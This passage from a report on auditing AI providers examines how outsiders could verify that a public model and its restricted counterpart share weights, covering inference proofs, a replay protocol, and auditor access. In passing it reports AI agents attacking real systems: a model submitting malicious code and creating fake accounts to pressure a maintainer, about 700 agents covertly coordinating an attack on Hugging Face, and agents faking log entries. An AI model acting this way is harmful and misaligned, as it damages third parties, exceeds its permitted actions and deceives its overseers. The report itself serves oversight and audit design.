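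The risk depends on how the developer changed the model. A steering vector added at one layer would make a single chunk wrong, so the sample would miss it 98% of the time. Llama-2-70B has 80 layers, each with one attention chunk. An adapter in all 80 attention chunks would escape only if all three random picks came from the other 81:

(81/161) × (80/160) × (79/159) = 12.5%

The developer must also commit to the values before anyone draws the sample. Otherwise it can alter its commitment until the sample misses the false chunk. On the small model GPT-2, each attempt took Lim and Yong 12.5 milliseconds.

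Two systems from November are much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, the company's open-source prototype. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. The other is a prover for exact integer models, which *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) compares with FlashProve. The table uses Solberg's figures for both, except for FlashProve's proving and checking times, which come from *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a different verification method.

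| | Lim and Yong | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-70B | Llama 4 with 400.7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B |
| What one proof covers | 5 of 163 chunks, at most 8 tokens | By default, one token after 1,024 others | All 64 layers and every generated token, in a sequence of 4,096 |
| Time to prove | 13.9 hours, including the inference | 58.8 seconds | 92.5 seconds |
| Time to check | 46 seconds | about 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
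| Size of proof | 4.3 MB | 18.8 MB | 135 MB |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes | No |

FlashProve comes closest to what Fable and Mythos would need, because it hides the weights and works on a very large model. In batches of 24, it averages about nine seconds per proof. But it doesn't check the random choice of tokens, and it accepts a reply that someone has cut short as a complete, shorter one. Sable checks both the choice of tokens and whether the reply was cut short, for about 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request. However, it doesn't hide the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak them.

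All three systems prove statements about an integer version of the model, while live services normally use floating-point numbers, which cause the rounding differences. The integer version's most likely token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions in Sable and at 91% to 93% in FlashProve. To prove its real answers exactly, Anthropic would have to serve the integer version to customers. Otherwise the proof would be about a similar model rather than the one that answered.

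Song's system tries to avoid this by checking random parts of the original floating-point calculation within a tolerance. Song has proved answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, in about 450 seconds each, and parts of the calculation for larger models. At the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the calculation wrong in every answer and still pass. That threshold may be acceptable for catching a provider that saves money by using a smaller model, but a steering vector at one layer would stay far below it. Lowering the threshold to 10% would require about 6.6 times as much work per proof.

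Even with proofs, outsiders still have to trust the cryptography and the software that makes and checks the proofs. Anthropic has machine-checked FlashProve's protocol but has only tested the programs that carry it out. Someone also has to confirm that the commitment belongs to the right product because, as Lim and Yong put it, "a commitment binds particular weights, not a marketing name".

### What matching weights leave open

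Even if Anthropic proved that every answer from Fable's main model came from the same weights as Mythos, a customer still wouldn't know whether a classifier had diverted the right requests, whether the router treated some accounts differently, or which instructions the software had placed ahead of the prompt. If Opus answered a flagged request, a proof could confirm that Opus wrote the answer but not that the request should have gone to Opus.

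A comparison of base weight files could have missed the safeguard that Anthropic hid in June. Song's system commits to hidden instructions and sampling rules, but it excludes external classifiers and summaries of the model's reasoning. Song suggests committing to each of these as a separate model. A complete check would also need the routing rules to confirm that the right model received each request.

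A developer that has also committed to its safeguards could still run the committed configuration on an auditor's test prompts and a different one on customers' requests. The auditor therefore has to choose which requests to check from live traffic, and the developer must not know in advance which ones will be chosen.

### A replay protocol for Fable and Mythos

Replay is the most practical basis for such a check, because it works on the service as it really runs and costs little more than answering the requests again. For one restricted model and its public release, it could go as follows:

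1. Anthropic commits to both full configurations. It hashes each part separately: weights, instructions, adapters, steering vectors, classifiers and their thresholds, routing rules, fallback models and sampling settings. It adds a secret random number to short items such as thresholds before hashing them, since outsiders could otherwise guess the values and test their guesses. Every change requires a new, dated commitment.
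2. The live services log each request with the configuration, seed, batch sizes, classifier scores and model that answered, along with a hash of late internal values. Each seed depends partly on a number from the customer, so that Anthropic can't try seeds until a replay happens to match.
3. At the end of each day, Anthropic commits to the complete log. Customers get a receipt for each answer and can check that the log includes it. Without receipts, Anthropic could leave out the requests that would fail.
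4. Only then does the auditor publish a random number that selects requests from both services.
5. A trusted machine replays each selected public request twice. The first replay uses Fable's full configuration. The second leaves out the classifiers and the fallback and loads the weights committed for Mythos, but keeps Fable's instructions, seed and other settings, because different instructions would change every answer.
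6. The machine also replays each selected Mythos request with Mythos's own committed configuration.

Comparing the live answer from Fable with its two replays narrows down the cause of a difference.

| Replay with safeguards | Replay without safeguards | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | No safeguard changed the answer |
| Matches | Differs | A committed safeguard acted, and the log should name it |
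| Differs | Matches | A safeguard failed to run, or its settings had changed |
| Differs | Differs | An error in the log, an unlisted component or different weights |

If the claim about the two models is true, every request that no safeguard affected should fall in the first row. The second row should contain the flagged requests, such as a user's request for a working exploit, which Opus answers. If a classifier cut an answer off partway, the text before the cut should still match the replay without safeguards.

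Anthropic then has to explain every mismatch in the last two rows, and the auditor can test each explanation with another replay. If Anthropic says that one server was still running last week's classifier, a replay with that classifier should reproduce the live answer exactly. If it doesn't, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. This check works much better with bit-exact replay than with Token-DiFR, which can't reliably judge a single short answer.

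Customers' privacy limits what the auditor may see. The trusted machine can report only matches and mismatches, so people read customers' text only when something needs explaining. Anthropic keeps traffic for 30 days, which is long enough for a daily draw. For agents, Anthropic would also have to keep the files, web pages and tool results the model read, because they are part of the input.

### How many requests to replay

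If a share p of requests deviates from the committed configuration, a random sample of n requests includes at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a deviation affecting 1% of requests, this reaches 95% when n is ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, so the auditor needs 299 requests. Total traffic does not matter as long as it is much larger than the sample. The table's right-hand column gives the number needed if the replay detects only half of the deviating answers, as might happen with a method that tolerates rounding.

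| Share of requests that deviate | Replay recognises every deviation | Replay recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 0.03% | 9,985 | about 20,000 |

The bottom row corresponds to Anthropic's estimate for June's hidden safeguard, if that estimate was a share of requests. Comparing pass rates on random prompts would have taken about 310 million answers from each service. Replay needs only about 10,000 because it detects each affected answer individually. The sample also comes from all customers, so it can include accounts that trigger a safeguard even if the auditor's own account never would.

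Cost is not a serious obstacle. Cankaya uses averages of 5,400 input tokens and 600 output tokens per request. At Fable 5.2's list prices, replaying 299 such requests costs about $20. Reproducing the rounding can require the original batch size, so the machine may have to fill each batch with other text. With batches of 64, replaying all 299 requests twice would still cost about $2,600, not counting hidden reasoning.

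If 299 randomly sampled requests replay with no unexplained mismatches, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all requests deviate, but not that none do. A random sample also contains few flagged requests, which the auditor needs to check whether the safeguards work as committed. If classifiers flag 5% of requests, the auditor would need about 6,000 random requests to get 300 flagged ones. Drawing 300 directly from the flagged requests in the log, in addition to the general sample, requires fewer replays.

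## What access outside auditors have been given and what they would need

A replay check requires Anthropic to show an outsider records and settings that customers never see. Since the June launch, the company has given several outside groups more access than customers get. Some tested Mythos, some Fable, and some read internal documents, but no outside tester appears to have published a finding on whether the two models have the same weights.

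### Who tested which configuration

Groups that measure dangerous capabilities usually get a model without its safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) calls this standard for cybersecurity evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards in July, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the model was deliberately given internet access. During the test, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute later replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which it published in October. So it could still study the behaviour after the incident and publish results unfavourable to Anthropic.

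Groups that want to know how good the product is get Fable, with its safeguards on.

| Outside group | What it worked with | Safeguards | Where the results appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, before launch | A pre-release checkpoint of Mythos 5 | Unclear | Anthropic's system card |
| UK AI Security Institute, July | Mythos 5 with internet access | Cyber safeguards off | The institute's own reports |
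| Artificial Analysis, before launch | Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as fallback | On | Its own benchmark results |
| Andon Labs | Fable 5 in a simulated business | On | Anthropic's system card |
| METR, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | No model tested | A review that Anthropic could have vetoed |
| METR, November | The internal risk report and other non-public data | – | Two reports that Anthropic could redact |

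Anyone who combines these results has to assume that the restricted and public versions have the same weights, so a long list of outside testers can make the developer's claim that they are the same model look better supported than it is.

Auditors are often short of time as well. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators still get days rather than weeks. The UK institute and Apollo Research, another testing group, had less than a week with the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. Auditors could compare a few thousand answers from Fable and Mythos in a week, but they would miss a change to a classifier the following month.

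Preparing material for an outside reviewer can help a developer find things it had missed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three. While collecting transcripts to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed some tests with internet access, and found a fourth case among them. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Someone assembling the settings of Fable and Mythos for an auditor might also find a forgotten difference between them.

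### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, assesses the dangers its models pose. The chapter on misalignment concentrates on Mythos 5 and another model, called Model 2. Anthropic concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that conclusion for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had the internal version, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the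 public evidence suggested.

That last finding is a good reason to let outsiders read unredacted documents. But the reviewers worked from only this document. If Anthropic's staff had been mistaken about which weights Fable's servers load, the document would have contained the same mistake, and the reviewers could not have detected it. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or stop its publication. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that none of their conclusions changed when Anthropic reviewed the text.

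Anthropic announced broader terms five days before that review came out. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has "employee-like access". Six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). The report also says that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, and that it compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in the largest banks.

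Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the two reports that METR published on 5 November, a wider right than the one it had described three weeks earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

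METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The redactions didn't stop METR from disagreeing in public, though readers can't check much of its reasoning.

Redaction would do less damage to a finding about Fable and Mythos than to one about how fast AI is speeding up research. Readers need the evidence on research speed because METR and Anthropic themselves were unsure how to interpret it. Whether two files match is simpler to establish, and METR could report that they match without revealing a trade secret. Readers would still want to know how METR checked, and whether it saw the files on the live servers or only copies.

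METR's embedded team is the obvious group to ask because it is already inside the company. But its tools, which are comparable to those of the risk teams, may not include the records of what runs in production, and the team has plenty of other work.

Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and that Anthropic said when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture's next contract depends on the company it is judging, though that doesn't necessarily make it lenient.

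### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research to investigate. They had a large amount of data to work with and a narrow brief.

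METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. The researchers and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions about which models took part, what their instructions were, what the agents did, how they worked together, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation were out of scope.

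The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* sets out METR's longer list of what such an investigation requires. The table compares that list with what the three researchers got.

| What METR says investigators need | What they got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
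| Complete transcripts or the test environments | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| To search the training data for similar incidents | Nothing, as the causes in training were out of scope |
| For the deepest investigations, to test the effect of removing parts of the training data | Nothing, for the same reason |

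OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't run the main model either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody could test how the model would behave in a slightly different situation. An auditor of Fable 5 would have a similar problem with the June version, because Anthropic no longer offers that version's safeguards. A developer that wants outsiders to check old claims has to keep the old configurations working.

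The researchers also depended on OpenAI to select the data. The first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the break-in. Agents that had used the message board without leaving those signs could be missing, and the researchers pointed out such gaps in their drafts. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board.

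METR then tested whether this set was complete by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity. (If all 100 messages had matched, the true share would be at least 97%, with 95% confidence.) An auditor could test Anthropic's logs the same way, by collecting 100 requests from willing customers and checking that the logs contain all of them.

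The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the investigation's transcripts, but OpenAI's cyber classifiers hindered the analysis until OpenAI gave the researchers access without them. METR calls that access crucial, and anyone who uses Fable to analyse logs of security work will probably need the same exemption. Over 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had faked. The fakes that the researchers found were small and obvious, but even a complete log can contain false entries.

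OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The private version of the report had over 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, so the researchers paraphrased others. They say in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction choices, though they stand by their conclusions. Anyone whose access depends on an invitation faces the same pressure. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of the models, worth roughly $400,000.

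### An experiment on swapped responses

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much difference deeper access makes if the developer might be dishonest. They studied a kind of cheating that resembles a hidden change to the prompt, in which an auditor sends a query x and the developer returns the model's response to a different input x̃.

They trained 1,500 small classifiers that each sort lists of five numbers into two classes. For each query, they picked x̃ as the nearest input for which the classifier gives the opposite answer with similar confidence, to make the swap hard to spot. Then they trained a detector on about 1,050 of the classifiers and tested it on about 240 others. The detector takes the query and the reported response as input and predicts whether the response matches the query. In some runs the response includes only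 the final answer. In others it also includes the raw score behind the answer, or the values in the classifier's hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between input and output.

| What the detector sees | Average gain in AUC |
|---|---|
| Only the final answer | None (AUC stays at about 0.50) |
| Also the raw score | 0.08 |
| Also the last hidden layer | 0.06 |
| Also the middle hidden layer | Almost none |
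| Also the first hidden layer | 0.05 |

When the detector had only answers to work from, it did no better than guessing, even with more queries or a larger detector. With all the internal values, the average rose to about 0.69, and more queries helped up to around 100 per classifier. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer helps because it keeps traces of the real input that later layers lose.

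The experiment understates how much black-box access can reveal about a language model. A classifier answers only yes or no, and either would look plausible for almost any input. Fable returns hundreds of words, so an answer to a different question would usually be obvious. The equality tests could detect even a lightly modified prompt on small models. The detector in the experiment also learned from a thousand similar classifiers with labelled examples of cheating, and nobody has a thousand versions of Fable to train a detector on.

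An AUC of 0.69 isn't much to rely on, either. Someone who holds the weights can do better by replaying the query.

In the other two tasks, the auditor could partly replace access with data. For measuring whether a classifier treats two groups differently, more queries and a larger detector helped more than access to internal values. For detecting lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer gave an AUC of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 from 3,000 transcripts without hidden-layer access. Combining the 3,000 transcripts with access to one hidden layer gave 0.98. But on kinds of lies that the detectors hadn't seen in training, the average AUC with full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and more data often made detection worse.

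Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies can bargain, with extra data or computing power making up for access that a company won't give. This would work for testing whether Fable and Mythos behave alike, because more answers from the models can make up for missing log probabilities. It would not work for showing that their weights are identical.

### Two scales for access and assurance

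Two papers from January 2026 propose scales for describing how deeply an auditor looked. Charnock and colleagues rate access. Their levels combine what evaluators can do with the model and what the developer tells them, and they treat the time allowed as a third aspect of access:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information. They think it may be enough for a minor update.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for models that are much more capable than their predecessors.
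- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for instance when the decision to release a model depends on the results.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to rate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. AAL-1 is the best of current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors take still less on trust at AAL-3 and AAL-4, and at AAL-4 they can rule out any deception large enough to matter. Neither level is feasible yet.

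Both scales are meant for safety audits in general, so the placement of each part of the same-model claim below is a judgement.

| Part of the claim | Access needed | Assurance needed |
|---|---|---|
| The weights are identical | AL3, or a hash comparison that the auditor watches | AAL-2 if the developer is honest but may be mistaken; AAL-4 to exclude deception |
| The list of differences is complete | AL1 can refute it; AL3 information is needed to support it | The same |
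| Each safeguard acts as described | AL1, with AL2 helping to explain failures | AAL-1 for the requests tested |
| The two behave alike when no safeguard acts | AL1 to both, or AL2 for a more sensitive test | AAL-1 for the prompts tested |
| All this stays true after launch | As above, for as long as the claim stands | AAL-2 with continuous monitoring |

The access scale doesn't fit this claim well because it describes access to a single model. An evaluator with AL3 access to a research copy of Mythos could read every weight and still not know what Fable's servers load. For this claim, AL1 access to both services is more useful than AL3 access to one. The auditor also needs far less access to the model than to the records about it. An auditor can find out whether two products load the same file without fine-tuning Mythos or seeing its training data.

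An AAL-2 audit, in which someone reads the deployment records and watches the hashes being calculated, can catch an honest mistake such as an old checkpoint on some servers. Ruling out that Anthropic shows the auditor one set of servers and runs customers on another would take an AAL-4 audit. The replay and attestation methods could bring audits closer to that level, but no auditor can honestly promise it at present.

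Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to come with the conditions under which they hold, and to lapse when those conditions change. They propose a new review after every major release and automated monitoring between audits, including monitoring for configuration changes.

For an auditor of the two models, the list of what to ask for is fairly short:

- accounts on both services, with written permission to compare them and publish the result
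- log probabilities from both, at least for harmless prompts
- the records that connect each product name to its weight files, adapters, system prompt, classifiers and routing rules
- the right to choose live requests for replay
- interviews with the engineers who run the two services
- renewed access after each release or change of safeguards

Anthropic has already given vetted customers the first half of the first item. METR's team may have some of the third and fifth.

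### Why developers hold back

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Those reasons also apply, less strongly, to sharing the information with a few auditors.

The most common objection to giving auditors access is that it could expose trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators can use log probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture. An evaluator who works for several companies might also unintentionally pass know-how between them. Sharing log probabilities therefore carries some risk, but a developer can limit how many it returns and to whom. Sharing hashes of the weights doesn't carry this risk.

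Security is a better objection to sharing the list of safeguards. An auditor who leaked a classifier's threshold and training examples could help the people the classifier is supposed to stop, and a dishonest evaluator could use an unsafeguarded model for an attack. The July incidents add another worry, because the models caused harm in test environments even though the testers had no ill intent. But an auditor comparing Fable and Mythos mostly needs harmless prompts and has no reason to connect either model to the internet.

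User privacy matters most for replay, since the auditor's sample consists of real conversations. Goyal and colleagues name privacy and trade secrets as main reasons companies resist giving access. Even if a trusted machine does the replay, somebody still has to read the requests that don't match. Asking customers for permission in advance would help, but the sample would no longer be random.

The developer's staff also have little time for audits. They have to prepare the data, supervise visitors and answer questions, often in the weeks before a release, when they are busiest. Charnock and colleagues suggest a single liaison for each audit and standard terms, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate every visit from the beginning.

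Other industries have dealt with most of these problems. The two January papers list precautions such as rooms where auditors may read documents but not copy them, temporary accounts, logs of every file an auditor opens, and nondisclosure agreements that cover only part of the team. Brundage and colleagues propose two versions of each report, a full one for the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, and a redacted one for the public. They note that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and hackers hired to test their security. Secure hardware could let evaluators analyse a model without seeing its weights, though Charnock and colleagues think it must first become more efficient and less cumbersome.

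On-site inspection addresses the objections about secrets better than it meets the public's need for evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. Cotra, who was one of the three investigators at OpenAI, also thinks it is too early to talk of verifying and auditing, because companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

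The criticism is convincing for a claim such as "the risk is low". It applies much less to the claim that two models have identical weights, which is either true or false, so two competent auditors should reach the same conclusion. The claim that the list of differences is complete falls in between, because the auditor has to decide what counts as a difference.

### What laws and codes require

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues explain that "appropriate" may mean best practice, the state of the art or "more innovative" methods, none of which the code defines. They match the three terms to AL1, AL2 and AL3. On that reading, a company could meet the code with AL1 access, which would let an evaluator test how a model behaves but not confirm which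 weights it runs on.

California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, mainly requires disclosure and incident reporting, and it gives outside auditors no general right to inspect a model. Goyal and colleagues write that its reporting duty covers "critical safety incidents", defined around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The attack on Hugging Face began in an evaluation and didn't trigger the duty. A developer that secretly served different weights under two names would be even further from meeting the definition, unless someone was seriously harmed.

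Some bills in Congress would require audits of frontier developers, according to Goyal and colleagues. The best known proposal, the FRONTIER Act, was still under debate in late October, by which time a draft bill by Anthropic had leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the draft as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others, that would have overridden a good deal of state law. He wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing. In a reply reproduced in the post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one California passed.

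Voluntary promises go further than the laws. Companies including Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The pledge does not specify what the auditors may see, and so far the terms have varied even between METR's reviews of Anthropic. Neither the EU code nor SB 53 entitles a private auditor to compare Fable and Mythos directly, so for now an auditor needs Anthropic's permission to do so.

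## What a developer should publish so that the claim can be tested

Anthropic could make its claim easier to check, even without giving an auditor access, by publishing a configuration record. This would be a dated document that lists what each service consists of, and Anthropic would publish a new version whenever anything on the list changes. Its system cards already contain some of this information, but each is more than 200 pages long and is written mainly to report test results.

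The record should have one column for each configuration that somebody can use, because one product name can cover several, as Anthropic's differing descriptions of Mythos 5.1 in the September card show. The public release, Fable 5.1, also needs several columns, because its default effort level is high in Claude Code and medium on claude.ai, according to *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's launch page for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1.

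Separate columns would also make mistakes easier to spot. Anthropic's launch page says that Mythos 5.1 is being deployed with safeguards that "restrict access to research biology capabilities", but vetted life scientists are supposed to get that access. Anthropic's card has nearly the same sentence about Fable 5.1, so the launch page probably names the wrong model.

### The fields of the record

| Field | False claim it would help expose | What can stay private |
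|---|---|---|
| Commitment to each weight file, with its numerical precision | "The weights are identical" | The weights |
| Every adapter, steering vector and added instruction, with the requests it acts on | "Only the safeguards differ" | The contents, if a commitment to them is public |
| Each safeguard, with its area, its action, its notice to the user and the accounts it covers | "We tell users whenever a safeguard acts" | Thresholds and training data |
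| Trigger rates, with the unit, product and period | "The safeguards rarely affect ordinary work" | Customers' requests |
| Fallback model for each area | "Flagged requests go to our next-best model" | Nothing, since users see the model's name anyway |
| Version number of every part, and a dated list of changes | "Nothing has changed since the test" | Details of an urgent fix, for a few weeks |
| Results for both configurations on the same tasks | "The two perform alike when no safeguard acts" | Dangerous tasks and answers, if the counts are public |

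A developer should write "none" in any field where it has nothing to report. If it leaves the adapter field blank, readers can't tell whether there are no adapters or the developer chose not to mention them. Writing "none" commits the developer to a claim that a single adapter would disprove.

The second field should include additions unrelated to misuse, such as watermarks. To comply with a European code on labelling AI-generated content, Anthropic watermarks text from models released after 2 August 2026. It presumably watermarks both 5.1 models, since it released them together. If only Fable had the watermark, an equality test might detect a difference between the two services even if their weights were identical.

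A safeguard can also depend on the account. People had extracted Claude's reasoning by editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the reasoning. Anthropic blocked this for API accounts created on or after 1 September, but older accounts can still do it for now. Two evaluators could therefore send Fable 5.1 the same edited conversation, get different results, and not know why unless the record listed which accounts the rule covers.

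### The record for the first two pairs

| Field | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the weights | Missing; Anthropic states that they are the same | Missing; Anthropic states that they are identical |
| Adapters, steering vectors and instructions | Partial; no itemised list | Partial; a general statement that only safeguards differ |
| Safeguards | Public for Fable, partial for Mythos | Public for Fable, partial for Mythos |
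| Trigger rates | Partial; under 5% of sessions at launch | Partial; only changes relative to Fable 5 |
| Fallback model | Public, but without the date of a later switch | Public |
| Versions and changes | Partial; spread over several pages | Partial; spread over several pages |
| Results for both | Partial | Partial; both scores in one of 14 rows of the summary table |

The description of the safeguards is the strongest part of what Anthropic has published. For Fable 5, Anthropic lists the areas they cover and explains what happens to a flagged request in the apps, in the API and elsewhere. For Fable 5.1, it also explains how the cyber safeguard works. A probe reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a separate language model. The system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. A checker can tell from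 this that the safeguard blocks answers rather than altering them.

The trigger rates are much harder to use. On the 5.1 launch page, Anthropic writes that its new cyber safeguards block 60% fewer false positives, and elsewhere that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. The first figure covers only harmless requests flagged by mistake, while the second covers every intervention, but only in Claude Code.

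The 85% figure for August's biology update has a similar problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives it for all biology-related fallbacks across the company's products, but on the September page Anthropic applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

None of these percentages can be combined with the launch figure of under 5% of sessions. Suppose a safeguard intervenes five times in each of 4 sessions out of 100, and an update reduces this to twice in each. Interventions fall by 60%, from 20 to 8, but the safeguard still affects 4% of sessions.

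Outsiders can't check a trigger rate averaged over all customers, so a developer should also publish the rate on a fixed, public set of prompts. If it reported 10% on 200 prompts, an evaluator who repeated the test would expect 20 blocks, give or take about 4. Forty blocks would show that the figure was wrong or out of date.

For most benchmarks, Anthropic reports a single score for both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The exception is Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic published the share of Fable's 990 trials that fell back, readers could better judge whether fallbacks explain that gap.

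The record also has to state how the developer scored fallbacks. Anthropic explains in a note under the launch table that on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark, both Fable models scored zero on any task where a safeguard intervened. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, Fable 5 scored zero on such tasks, but an Opus model finished them for Fable 5.1. The AutomationBench score rose from 17.1% for Fable 5 to 31.4% for Fable 5.1, and some of that gain may come from the change in scoring.

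### What the changelog keeps and what it loses

The June card opens with a changelog, the closest thing Anthropic has published to a dated list of changes for Fable 5. Some entries give a checker the detail they need. For example, on 25 June Anthropic corrected the summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. The entry gives both wordings, so anyone who finds "low" in an older quotation can see that it was accurate at the time.

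The entry on Fable's original safeguard, which launched in June and weakened answers without telling the user, is less helpful. Anthropic lists the sections it changed and describes the new safeguard, but doesn't reproduce the old text. The card's current passage omits the methods Anthropic had named and its estimate of how much traffic the old safeguard would affect. Removing the estimate made sense because that safeguard no longer existed, but Anthropic didn't replace it with a rate for the new one.

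Anthropic also removed a footnote about the alignment of models running the earlier safeguard, saying the footnote was no longer relevant. Readers still need it to determine what customers used between 9 and 11 June and whether Mythos's safety results applied to what they used.

The old wording survives mainly because other people copied it. For example, a reader's comment on a mirror of the forum Hacker News still contains the passage in which Anthropic disclosed the safeguard. A developer should keep every earlier version of its record online, with a hash of each, so that nobody has to rely on forum comments.

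The changelog also follows the document and not the service. A list of changes to Fable 5 itself would need at least these entries after the launch:

- 11 June: the safeguard for AI development becomes a visible fallback.
- 12 June: Anthropic suspends the service.
- 1 July: the service returns with a stricter cyber classifier.
- By 7 August: Opus 5 has replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology.
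- 7 August: Anthropic retrains the biology classifier.

The changelog in a 22 July copy of the system card lists a switch from British to American spelling but not the new cyber classifier. A system card describes tests from before a release, and Anthropic announced the classifier in a separate post. But someone who reads only the card would conclude that the service had not changed since 11 June.

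The date of the switch to Opus 5 is the hardest to establish. Anthropic mentions the switch only in passing, while explaining the new biology classifier. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic's June launch post, still names Opus 4.8 as the fallback. The post's only edit note credits a company with developing some of the test material and doesn't mention the switch.

### Proposals that cover part of the record

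After the hidden safeguard came to light, the research organisation Forethought proposed that AI companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that alter answers only under certain conditions. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, which Forethought published in July, says employees should feel as free to report a breach of this pledge as they would to report a violation of the company's published rules for the model's behaviour. It also says companies should prominently disclose the interventions they do use.

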